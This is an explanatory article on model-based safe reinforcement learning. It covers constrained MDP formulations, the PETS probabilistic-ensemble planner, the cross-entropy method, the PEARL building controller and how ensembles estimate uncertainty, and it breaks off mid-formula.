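# Model-based safe reinforcement learning with model predictive control and probabilistic ensembles

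## What is model-based safe reinforcement learning, and what do PETS and PCPO each contribute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent has to do its task well while keeping some measure of danger or damage within a limit. A model-based agent learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to choose actions that look both useful and safe.

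Neither PETS nor PCPO is a model-based safe reinforcement learning method, so it is misleading to group them under that heading, as people often do. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), from 2018, learns a model and plans with it but has no safety constraint. PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimization), from 2020, has a safety constraint but no model or planner.

### A vehicle, a goal and a hazard

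OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which a robot crosses a cluttered space and incurs a cost, separate from its reward, whenever it runs into the clutter. For example, a small vehicle might have to reach a goal marker on the far side of an open floor, with a circular hazard on the shortest route.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. In this example, it consists of the vehicle's position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazard. The list is longer for a real car, and Yatawatta (2024), in *Reinforcement learning*, includes the fuel level, the road signs, the pedestrians and the motion of other vehicles. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as setting a steering angle and a throttle. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the vehicle does better at reaching the goal.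 A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, which lasts 200 steps in this example.

If the next state depends only on the current state and action (plus chance), the set-up is a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost $c$ alongside the reward $r$, and a limit $d$ on that cost. For the vehicle, let $c=1$ on every step inside the hazard and $c=0$ on every other step. The problem is then

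$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost does not exceed $d$. The expectation averages over everything random, including the starting position, the slipping of the wheels and any random choices in the policy. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps less weight; the examples here set $\gamma$ to 1, so costs are plain counts of steps. Eitan Altman set out the CMDP in a 1999 book, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable.

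Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward may not make an agent safe. OpenAI gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

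Someone still has to write the cost function or learn it from human data, and any danger missing from it stays unconstrained. Critics therefore argue that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that the methods for learning rewards from people also work for costs, and that a cost such as "do not hit a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

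### What "within the limit" can mean

The CMDP formula constrains an average, and an average is only one of the things a designer might mean by safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven formulations. Three of them cover most of what follows, and for the vehicle they look like this:

- An expected-cost constraint limits the average number of hazard steps per episode, here to 1: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t c(s_t)]\le 1$.
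- A per-step constraint permits no hazard step at all: $c(s_t)=0$ for every $t$, in every episode.
- A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any hazard step, here to 5%: $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\,c(s_t)=1 \text{ for some } t\,]\le 0.05$.

Four invented policies show how far apart these are.

| Policy | Average hazard steps per episode | Episodes with any hazard step | Expected cost ≤ 1 | No violation at any step | Chance of violation ≤ 5% |
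|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the hazard's edge for 1 step, every episode | 1 | 100% | met | broken | broken |
| Crosses the hazard for 20 steps in 5 episodes out of 100 | 1 | 5% | met | broken | met |
| Gets stuck in the hazard for 100 steps in 2 episodes out of 100 | 2 | 2% | broken | broken | met |
| Takes a wide detour, every episode | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |

The edge-clipping policy satisfies the CMDP constraint even though it enters the hazard in every episode. That may be fine if the hazard is a patch of mud, but if it is a stairwell, the policy wrecks a vehicle each time. Only the detour passes the per-step test, and its route is longer. Wachi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that formulations that require safety with certainty usually bring lower reward.

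Averaging can also hide a bad starting point. Suppose the vehicle starts from one of ten places with equal probability, drives safely from nine of them, and always spends 10 steps in the hazard from the tenth. The average is again 1. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) is motivated by this problem, that a policy can satisfy a constraint on an expectation over starting states and still be unsafe from some of them.

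Expected cost is still suitable for quantities that add up, where no single step counts as an accident. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), avoiding accidents and damage requires a constraint at every decision step.

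A bridge runs from expected cost to the chance constraint. The probability that a count is at least 1 never exceeds the average of the count, so

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{any hazard step}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of hazard steps}].$$

A designer whose algorithm handles only expected costs can therefore enforce the 5% chance constraint by lowering the limit on expected hazard steps from 1 to 0.05. However, the lower limit also rules out some policies that meet the chance constraint. The policy that crosses for 20 steps in 5 episodes out of 100 is one of them, because it averages 1 hazard step per episode, twenty times the new limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

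### Safe while learning, or safe once finished

Everything above concerns a fixed policy. A learning agent goes through many policies before its final one, and the early ones are usually bad. Their mistakes are harmless in a simulator but cause collisions when the agent trains on the real floor.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, along with the final policy's reward and constraint satisfaction, because testing the final policy doesn't measure safety during training. Suppose two training runs of 1,000 episodes, or 200,000 steps, each end with the same harmless detour, but the vehicle spent 4,000 steps in the hazard during the first run and 40 during the second. The average cost is 0.02 per step for the first run and 0.0002 for the second.

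Even a measure taken over training can make a learner look safer than it is. Suppose the limit is 1 and the learner alternates between a policy with expected cost 0 and one with expected cost 2. The excesses are −1 and +1, so they sum to zero, although every other policy broke the limit. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes this soft accounting, which permits cancellation, from a hard requirement that every episode satisfy the constraint.

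*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) explains that the hard requirement is difficult to meet because an agent that must never break the constraint cannot try everything, and it needs more accurate estimates of what its next policy will do before running it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states that with deep neural networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never runs a constraint-breaking policy during training.

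### Learning with and without a model

A model-free learner improves its policy directly from the rewards and costs it records as the vehicle drives. A model-based learner uses the same drives to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The learner then uses this model to choose actions. Because the model does not depend on the reward, it can still be used after the goal marker moves.

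The main attraction of model-based reinforcement learning is that it needs fewer real samples. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, and report that it needed 125 times fewer samples than a standard model-free algorithm on one simulated running task. This matters even more for safety, because fewer real steps leave fewer occasions for a real accident, and the vehicle can drive through the hazard inside the model without harm. But if the agent must also learn the cost function from data, as in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), it needs some real examples of violations, so a model reduces the number of accidents but does not eliminate them.

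The usual way to turn a dynamics model into behaviour is model predictive control, or MPC. It is a loop:

1. Read the current state.
2. Propose many candidate action sequences, each (say) 25 steps long.
3. Run each candidate through the dynamics model and add up the predicted reward.
4. Take the best sequence, execute its first action, and throw the other 24 away.
5. Record what happened, and return to the first step.

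The controller discards 24 of its 25 planned actions and replans from the real state at each step, which corrects prediction errors before they compound. It therefore needs no stored policy. Its weakness is that the score ignores everything beyond the 25-step horizon, so a plan can score well and still leave the vehicle heading for a hazard too fast to stop.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A planner is only as good as its predictions, and predictions can be uncertain for two reasons.

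Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system or its measurements that more data would not remove, such as wheels slipping by a slightly different amount each time they cross gravel.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, for example about a corner of the floor where the vehicle has never driven. Data from that corner would reduce it.

The planner should always keep a wider margin around the hazard on gravel, but it can either avoid the unknown corner or visit it carefully to collect data. Chua and colleagues point out that an exploration method that confuses these two kinds of uncertainty may keep choosing noisy actions in the hope of learning something, even though more data won't reduce the noise. For a safety constraint, the dangerous mistake is the opposite one, where the planner trusts a model's prediction of a clean pass even though the model has no data near the hazard.

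### Where PETS and PCPO fit

PETS is an unconstrained planner with a learned model. The model is a set of neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks captures epistemic uncertainty. The planner is an MPC loop. What it maximises is the predicted reward,

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_\tau,a_\tau)\big],$$

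and no cost or limit appears in this objective or anywhere else in the algorithm. With the hazard on the shortest route, and nothing in the reward to discourage it, PETS will plan straight through, and a better model only makes the crossing more efficient. A user could subtract a penalty from the reward, but that brings back the guesswork about the fine. PETS also averages the reward over its predicted futures, so a plan that goes badly in a few of them can still win.

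*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, a model-free algorithm that updates a policy under a constraint, without a dynamics model or planning. In each round, PCPO runs the current policy in the environment, uses the recorded trajectories to shift the policy toward more reward and then back toward the set of policies that meet the constraint, and discards the data. The constraint is on expected discounted cost, the same type of constraint that the edge-clipping policy satisfied. Because PCPO learns only from trajectories that its own policies produced, a vehicle that starts with no knowledge of the hazard has to drive into it before the update can respond.

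PCPO does not guarantee safety during training either. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit, but the bound allows some overshoot. Mestres and colleagues place PCPO among methods that generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout learning, and Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for it during training or after convergence. Liu and colleagues make the stronger criticism that "projection-based" methods must constantly violate constraints in order to learn. They cite CPO (constrained policy optimization), a predecessor of PCPO, under that label, not PCPO itself, but their reasoning applies to any method that learns about hazards only by running its policy.

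PETS and PCPO cannot be combined without changes, because PCPO corrects the parameters of a policy and PETS has no policy. One solution is to keep a PETS-style model and planner and add the constraint to the planner. Liu and colleagues do this by requiring the predicted cost to be zero at every step of the plan. Another solution is to use the learned model to help train a policy and constrain that policy.

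Either way, combining PETS and PCPO requires a rule that neither contains for how uncertainty about the model should affect whether a plan is judged safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one such rule, which requires the policy to satisfy the constraints under the worst of a set of plausible models.

Rules of this kind are still hard to apply early in training, when the model has learned from very little data. Safe model-based methods generally deal with this by assuming more at the outset. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), they tend to require a rough model of the dynamics, a set of states already known to be safe, and a backup controller that can keep the system in those states, and even then their guarantees hold only with high probability.

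## How does PETS learn a model and plan with it?

PETS learns from its own driving, one trial (episode) at a time. It has no model in the first trial, so the controller picks random steering and throttle for 200 steps, with nothing to keep the vehicle out of the hazard. PETS then fits a dynamics model to those 200 transitions, uses it to plan its actions in a second trial, adds the 200 new transitions to the old ones, and retrains the model.

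The model stays fixed within a trial. If the vehicle hits an unexpected slick patch at step 30, the planner replans from the vehicle's true position at step 31, but the model's predictions about slick patches do not improve until the trial ends.

### Fitting the networks

Each network takes the current state and action and predicts the change in the state, $\Delta s$. Adding this to the current state gives the next one. Most of the state changes little over one short step, so a network that predicted the whole next state would largely have to learn to copy its input. Headings of 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers, so Chua and colleagues feed the networks the sine and cosine of each angle.

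A network's prediction is a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance for each component of the state. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that this distribution assigns to what really happened. Without constants, and with $\mu$ written as a prediction of the next state, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^{\top}\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$

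where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the variances.

For one component with prediction error $e$ and predicted variance $v$, each term of the sum is $e^2/v+\log v$. Suppose the network misses the vehicle's position by 0.1 m. If it predicted a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the loss is $100-9.2=90.8$, a large penalty for overconfidence. If it predicted 1 m, the loss is 0.01. The loss is lowest, at $1-4.6=-3.6$, if it predicted 0.1 m, because $e^2/v+\log v$ is smallest at $v=e^2$. Training therefore pushes the predicted variance toward the typical squared error in each situation, which is larger on gravel than on a smooth floor. The loss doesn't constrain the predicted variance in situations without data, so Chua and colleagues clip it to the range seen in training.

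PETS trains five such networks. Each has three layers of 500 units (250 for the half-cheetah task described below) and its own *bootstrapped* training set, which PETS builds by drawing $N$ times at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded transitions. Some transitions appear several times in a set, and about 37% don't appear at all. Where the vehicle has driven often, all five sets contain many similar examples, so the networks' predictions tend to be similar. Where it has driven only once or twice, some sets contain the relevant transitions and others don't.

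### Simulating 20 futures for each plan

To score a candidate action sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called *particles*, and simulates the same actions from each. At each step, one of the five networks predicts a Gaussian distribution over a particle's next state, and PETS samples from it. After the last step, PETS adds up the reward along each particle's path and averages the 20 totals.

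The two variants of trajectory sampling differ in how they pair particles with networks. TS1 picks a random network for each particle at every step. TS∞ assigns each particle a network at the start and never changes it. This treats the true dynamics as fixed over time and makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ can change a prediction a great deal. Suppose the five networks predict that the vehicle drifts sideways by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cm per step. After 25 steps under TS∞, the particles sit at −50, −25, 0, 25 and 50 cm, with a standard deviation of about 35 cm. Under TS1, the standard deviation is only about 7 cm, because each particle keeps switching networks and the differences mostly cancel. If the hazard begins 40 cm to one side of the planned path, a fifth of the particles end up inside it under TS∞ and practically none do under TS1.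 Chua and colleagues found little difference in performance between propagation methods, but they measured only reward, and the choice matters more for a planner with a safety limit.

Both variants are still in use. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes the standard procedure as choosing a new network at random at every step, while the building controller PEARL keeps each particle with one network.

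### Searching with the cross-entropy method

PETS now needs good candidates to score. The cross-entropy method, or CEM, finds them in rounds:

1. Start with a mean and a spread for every action in the plan.
2. Draw 500 action sequences from that distribution and score each one with the particles.
3. Keep the best few, called the elites (say, the top 50).
4. Replace the mean and spread with those of the elites, and draw again.

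Suppose the first steering angle starts with a mean of 0° and a spread of 20°. If most of the elites begin with a left turn, their average might be 12° to the left with a spread of 9°, and the next round samples mostly around that angle. After the last round, PETS executes the first action of the optimised sequence, as in any MPC loop.

The simpler alternative, random shooting, draws all action sequences from one fixed distribution and keeps the best. It works less well as plans get longer and robots get more joints. In the half-cheetah task, the controller sets six motor commands per step, so a 30-step plan contains 180 numbers. If a good plan needed just 20 of those numbers to fall in the correct half of their range, about one random plan in a million would qualify.

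Chua and colleagues tested both searches on half-cheetah with 2,500 sequences each, which CEM split into five rounds of 500. CEM earned significantly more reward. For this test they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, so model errors could not affect the result. The test therefore can't show whether a stronger search is also better at finding plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

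### What one action costs to compute

With that budget and 20 particles per sequence, PETS simulates $2{,}500\times 20=50{,}000$ trajectories to choose one action. The vehicle's plans are 25 steps long, so each action requires 1.25 million network predictions, and a 200-step trial requires 10 million simulated trajectories.

Chua and colleagues say that real robots should make at least 20 decisions per second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each. A graphics processor can compute many of the predictions in parallel, but each step of a trajectory depends on the state from the step before, and each round of CEM depends on the elites from the round before. Five rounds of 25 steps therefore make 125 batches of 10,000 predictions that have to run one after another, so each batch can take at most 0.4 milliseconds.

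Planning time did not limit the 2018 experiments, because a simulator can be paused while the planner runs. In three of the four tasks, each simulated step lasted 0.01 seconds, so a physical robot acting at that rate would have had 10 milliseconds for each decision. The paper does not report how long PETS took to plan.

A designer can reduce computation by using fewer action sequences, a shorter horizon or fewer particles, but with fewer particles the planner is more likely to miss rare accidents. If a plan has a 5% chance of taking the vehicle into the hazard, then even with a perfect model and 20 particles, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that no particle enters it. A planner that had to check a small probability of harm would need many more particles than one that only compares average rewards.

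### The 2018 experiments

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In cartpole, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. In reacher and pusher, a seven-jointed robot arm reaches for a target or pushes an object. Half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with a 17-dimensional state.

PETS matched the final performance of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials on every task. On half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC (soft actor-critic), another model-free algorithm; the 125-fold saving reported earlier was relative to PPO. It also did much better than an earlier model-based method that used a single deterministic network. A planner built on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns well from little data, slightly outperformed PETS on cartpole, the only task where any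 method beat it. The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of data points, and Chua and colleagues could not run that planner on the three larger tasks.

These results were important in 2018 because people generally thought of model-based methods with neural networks as quick learners that ended up with worse behaviour than model-free ones. Chua and colleagues took PETS apart to see which components had closed the gap. They compared four models:

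- PE, the full ensemble of probabilistic networks
- P, a single probabilistic network
- DE, an ensemble of networks that predict a single value and no variance
- D, one such deterministic network

Probabilistic ensembles (PE) performed best, followed by single probabilistic networks (P), deterministic ensembles (DE) and single deterministic networks (D), except on cartpole. The method of passing uncertainty forward through time mattered much less than the type of model. The alternatives to trajectory sampling included following only the average prediction and refitting a single Gaussian to the particles at each step. Refitting was competitive on the small tasks but unreliable on half-cheetah. Most of the benefit came from the model and how it was trained, and the 20 particles added comparatively little reward.

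In another test, Chua and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. The probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than the deterministic ones.

The PETS experiments also varied the planning horizon. A plan that is too short misses later consequences, while a long one accumulates prediction errors. Deterministic models did badly when the horizon was too long. Probabilistic models were less affected because their particles drift apart over time. Once the particles are widely scattered, the average reward far ahead hardly depends on which actions the planner picks, so the planner effectively ignores what it cannot predict. This is useful for maximizing average reward but a drawback for safety, because a hazard in the unpredictable part of the plan also has little influence on the choice of action.

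The published learning curves show the highest reward seen so far, averaged over 10 repetitions of each experiment, so they can never fall. If four successive trials earn 100, 900, −200 and 300, the curve shows 100, 900, 900 and 900, which hides the poor third trial. The curves therefore show how soon PETS first performs well, but not how reliably it does so afterwards. Chua and colleagues also measured no safety cost, so we can't determine from their experiments how much damage PETS would do before reaching a good policy.

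### PETS in a building

PEARL adapts PETS to control heating and cooling in buildings with a comfort limit. Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2022) introduced it in *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* for buildings with no simulator or past data to train on. PEARL keeps the probabilistic ensemble and trajectory sampling but replaces CEM with MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a similar search that gives the better elites more weight when it updates the mean.

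PEARL begins with a three-hour commissioning period, during which it picks the action sequences whose predicted rewards vary most across the particles, since these are meant to be the most informative. Each step lasts ten minutes (Jeen, 2024, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*), so three hours yields only 18 transitions. The model's predictions became noticeably better than an untrained network's only after 72 hours of this exploration. PEARL still performed well over the year with a three-hour start, probably helped by retraining at the end of every day, but it must have planned its first days with a very poor model. Its exploration rule also has no safety limit, unlike that of an earlier data-centre controller discussed by Jeen and colleagues, which explored at random within a safe operating range taken from historical data.

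Jeen and colleagues compared PEARL with a rule-based thermostat controller and three other learners over one simulated year in each of three buildings. MPC-DNN plans with a deterministic network and random shooting. "Days outside range" counts the days when the building's mean temperature was outside 19–24 °C. Each cell lists the mixed-use building, the office and the seminar centre, in that order.

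| Controller | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂) | Days outside range | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68.1 / 9.6 / 19.7 | 2.5% / 1.6% / 0% | not given |
| PPO | 48.8 / 12.1 / 20.0 | 48.5% / 31.5% / 51.2% | 0.02–0.03 |
| SAC | 48.8 / 11.9 / 20.4 | 0% / 6.6% / 29.3% | 0.03 |
| MPC-DNN | 48.0 / 11.9 / 20.4 | 13.4% / 9.9% / 49.1% | 0.03–0.04 |
| PEARL | 46.7 / 10.5 / 20.0 | 0.5% / 1.5% / 0% | 0.85–0.91 |

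The headline result is a 31% cut in emissions compared with the rule-based controller, but PEARL achieved this only in the mixed-use building. It emitted about 9% more than the rule-based controller in the office and slightly more in the seminar centre. Even in the mixed-use building, SAC's emissions were only about 5% above PEARL's, and it had no days outside the temperature range. PEARL's clearer advantage over the other learners is that it kept temperatures in range in all three buildings.

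It did so without a constraint. The reward subtracts weighted emissions and a penalty that grows with the square of the temperature error. This is the fixed fine described earlier, and someone has to choose its weight. Jeen and colleagues observe that some of the other learners achieved low emissions by shutting off the heating and cooling equipment and letting the building become uncomfortable. The safety measure is also lenient, because a building's mean temperature over a day can be 21 °C while one room is freezing, or while the whole building overheats in the afternoon and is cold at night.

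PEARL took up to 0.91 seconds to choose an action, roughly 26 to 29 times as long as MPC-DNN, although both planned with the same number of candidate sequences over the same horizon. Most of the extra time presumably goes to particles and repeated rounds of search. The delay doesn't matter for a controller that acts every ten minutes, but a robot with 50 milliseconds to decide would need a planner about 18 times faster.

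Jeen and colleagues also repeated part of the 2018 ablation in the mixed-use building and got a different result. Changing the planner from random shooting to MPPI improved the probabilistic version's reward from −730,000 to −565,000, but the deterministic version scored slightly better with MPPI, at −528,000. They call this surprising and still recommend probabilistic networks because these may help in other settings. The simulated buildings contain no randomness for a predicted variance to capture, which could explain the result, although the variance did help on the standard MuJoCo tasks, which have no built-in noise either. The comparison covers one building and includes no measure of spread between runs, so it doesn't overturn the 2018 ranking, but it suggests that the ranking may not carry over from robots to other systems.

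### A re-test of the ensemble

Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, tested on three of the original tasks whether better-trained ensembles would improve PETS's planning. Independently trained networks can end up making nearly identical predictions, so Kaur compared the standard PETS ensemble with five methods that train the networks jointly and push them to differ.

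On cartpole, all six methods scored between 195.7 and 197.3. On pusher, all five alternatives beat the standard ensemble's −69.0, with scores from −62.1 to −45.4. On half-cheetah, Kaur's own method averaged 6,185 against the standard ensemble's 5,394, and the other four alternatives scored lower than the standard ensemble. The half-cheetah and pusher results come from only two runs each, and the standard ensemble's half-cheetah score has a reported spread of 1,441, almost twice the gap between it and Kaur's method. Pusher is the only task where the alternatives seem to offer a real improvement.

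Unlike the 2018 curves, these scores average the reward over every episode, so a bad episode lowers the score. To choose each action on half-cheetah, Kaur used five rounds of 800 sequences with 20 particles per sequence, which makes 80,000 simulated trajectories. One run of 400 episodes with 1,000 steps each therefore needs about 32 billion simulated trajectories.

### PETS beside newer model-based learners

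As of 2026, researchers still use parts of PETS but rarely treat the whole algorithm as the strongest baseline. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls the probabilistic ensemble a particularly successful architecture and pairs it with trajectory sampling. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bonus to this kind of planning for actions expected to yield information. Each network in its ensemble predicts the reward as well as the next state.

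Two recent benchmark papers don't include PETS among their baselines. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) compares its method with SAC, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, BMPC and several others, and *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) also uses DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. These choices show which methods researchers now consider strong competition, but they don't measure how far behind PETS would finish.

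DreamerV3 trains a policy on trajectories generated by its model, so it doesn't have to search for a plan at every step. TD-MPC2 is closer to PETS because it still plans at every step, using MPPI. Unlike PETS, it also learns a policy, which supplies promising actions to the search, and a value function, which estimates all the reward still to come from a given state. The planner adds this estimate at the end of each plan, so the plan's score roughly reflects what happens beyond the horizon.

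These methods have also been tested more thoroughly. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two planners, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, with two model-free algorithms, PPO and SAC, on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks. Both planners did better than the model-free algorithms on the mean, the spread and the 5th percentile of performance, which reflects poor results.

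Planning still improves performance. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 averages 657 points out of 1,000 on DeepMind Control with its sampling-based planner, 433 with a gradient-based planner instead, and 367 when its learned policy acts alone. The scores vary widely between tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that sampling many plans finds better actions than the learned policy does.

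CEM is still in use, often with a different kind of model. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses it to plan with a *latent* model, which predicts a compressed numerical code learned from observations. CEM searches for the actions that bring the predicted code closest to the goal's code, and the robot replans after executing them.

The computation required for the search remains a practical obstacle. *PILOT* (2026) tested CEM planning on a real robot arm, with 20 trials of each of four manipulation tasks. A plain planner completed none of the trials within the time allowed for planning, even though it had a photograph of the finished task to aim for. A learned policy without planning succeeded in 13.8% of trials. *PILOT* breaks each task into imagined subgoals and starts the search from the policy's suggestion. On the task used to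 study this starting point, starting from the suggestion raised the success rate when planning time was short. Other methods improve CEM's samples with gradient descent, and *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) cites several of them alongside PETS.

PETS, the older design, still has one advantage for safety work because it predicts physical quantities such as position and speed. A designer can write "stay 40 cm from the hazard" directly as a condition on the predicted states. A latent code has no explicit coordinate for that distance, so a planner that uses one needs another learned function to recover the distance or predict the cost, and that function can also be wrong.

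## How well does an ensemble register what its model does not know?

A rule such as "stay 40 cm from the hazard" needs a margin for prediction errors, and in PETS that margin can only be based on the ensemble. An ensemble can identify well where its model is likely to be wrong and still badly underestimate the size of the error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found this in a learned model of a four-legged robot.

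### Splitting the predicted variance

Suppose five networks predict how far the vehicle will travel in the next second. Their means are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.0 m, and each network predicts a variance of 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 20 cm). *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* treats the ensemble's prediction as a mixture, which means picking one network at random and then sampling from its Gaussian. For $B$ networks with means $\mu_b$ and variances $\sigma_b^2$, the average square of such a sample is the average of $\sigma_b^2+\mu_b^2$. Subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the variance:

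$$\text{Var}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The first term is the average noise the networks predict, and the second is the disagreement between their means. In the example, the overall mean is 1.2 m and the squared deviations are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.64. Their average, 0.164, is the epistemic variance. The aleatoric variance is 0.04, so disagreement accounts for about 80% of the total variance.

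Nearly all of that disagreement comes from the fifth network. Without it, the epistemic variance would be 0.005, about 33 times smaller. In an ensemble of only five networks, the estimate can depend on whether one happens to extrapolate differently from the rest.

A single variance also does not capture the shape of the predicted distribution. If the hazard begins 1.8 m ahead, the fifth network predicts an 84% chance of reaching it and the other four predict almost none, so the mixture gives about 17%. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives only 9%. A designer who cares about the probability of entering the hazard should therefore count the particles that enter it rather than rely on the total variance.

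Chua and colleagues point out that TS∞ allows the same split over a whole plan. The aleatoric part is the average variance among particles that share a network, and the epistemic part is the variance among the networks' mean predictions. With 20 particles and five networks, though, each mean comes from only four particles. In the example, sampling noise would add about 0.008 to the epistemic figure after one step, even if all five networks agreed exactly.

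*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) similarly argues that the widely used variance of ensemble predictions mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. It instead uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the mixture of the members' predicted distributions minus the average entropy of those distributions. The divergence is zero when all members predict the same distribution, however noisy that distribution is.

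### Why the networks disagree away from the data

The networks agree in places where the vehicle has driven often, because they all fit similar data there. In a corner with no data, the training loss does not constrain their predictions. Each network's prediction there depends on its random initial weights and resampled training set, so the five usually disagree.

Chua and colleagues trained two networks on 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle. The networks agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them.

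The training loss does not reward disagreement between the networks in an ensemble, so networks with the same architecture and training procedure can extrapolate in the same way. Suppose the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² and has only driven at 0.8 to 1 m/s. Over that range, a straight line fits its stopping distance almost perfectly. If all five networks extend the line to 3 m/s, they predict a stopping distance of about 2.3 m, while the true distance is 4.5 m. The epistemic variance is then close to zero, although the vehicle overshoots the predicted stopping point by more than two metres.

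Larger networks may make this worse. Kaur cites research showing that ensemble members become less diverse as the networks grow, and that training the members to differ can make their predictions less accurate.

Kaur also measured how much disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs in ensembles of image classifiers. When a standard ensemble trained on photographs of animals and vehicles received photographs of house numbers, its members disagreed 1.9 times as much as on ordinary test images. For an ensemble trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the ratio was 6.0. A threshold at three times the usual disagreement would, on average, flag the digits but not the house numbers. *UNIQ* (2026) calls ensemble variance a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, but also notes that the scale depends on the task.

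### When a network's own variance fails

The aleatoric part of the uncertainty estimate is also unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. A network typically outputs the logarithm of the variance, and the program takes the exponential to get a positive value. This magnifies any error in the output. If an unfamiliar state shifts the output from −4 to 5, the variance jumps from 0.02 to 148.

Chua and colleagues noticed that the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded toward infinity on unseen states. When it explodes, the particles scatter so widely that the plan's score becomes meaningless. Collapse is more dangerous because the prediction then appears certain when it is only a guess.

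PETS keeps the variance in range with a smooth function, $\text{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$, which is close to 0 when $x$ is very negative and close to $x$ when $x$ is large. If $\ell$ is the raw log-variance, PETS computes

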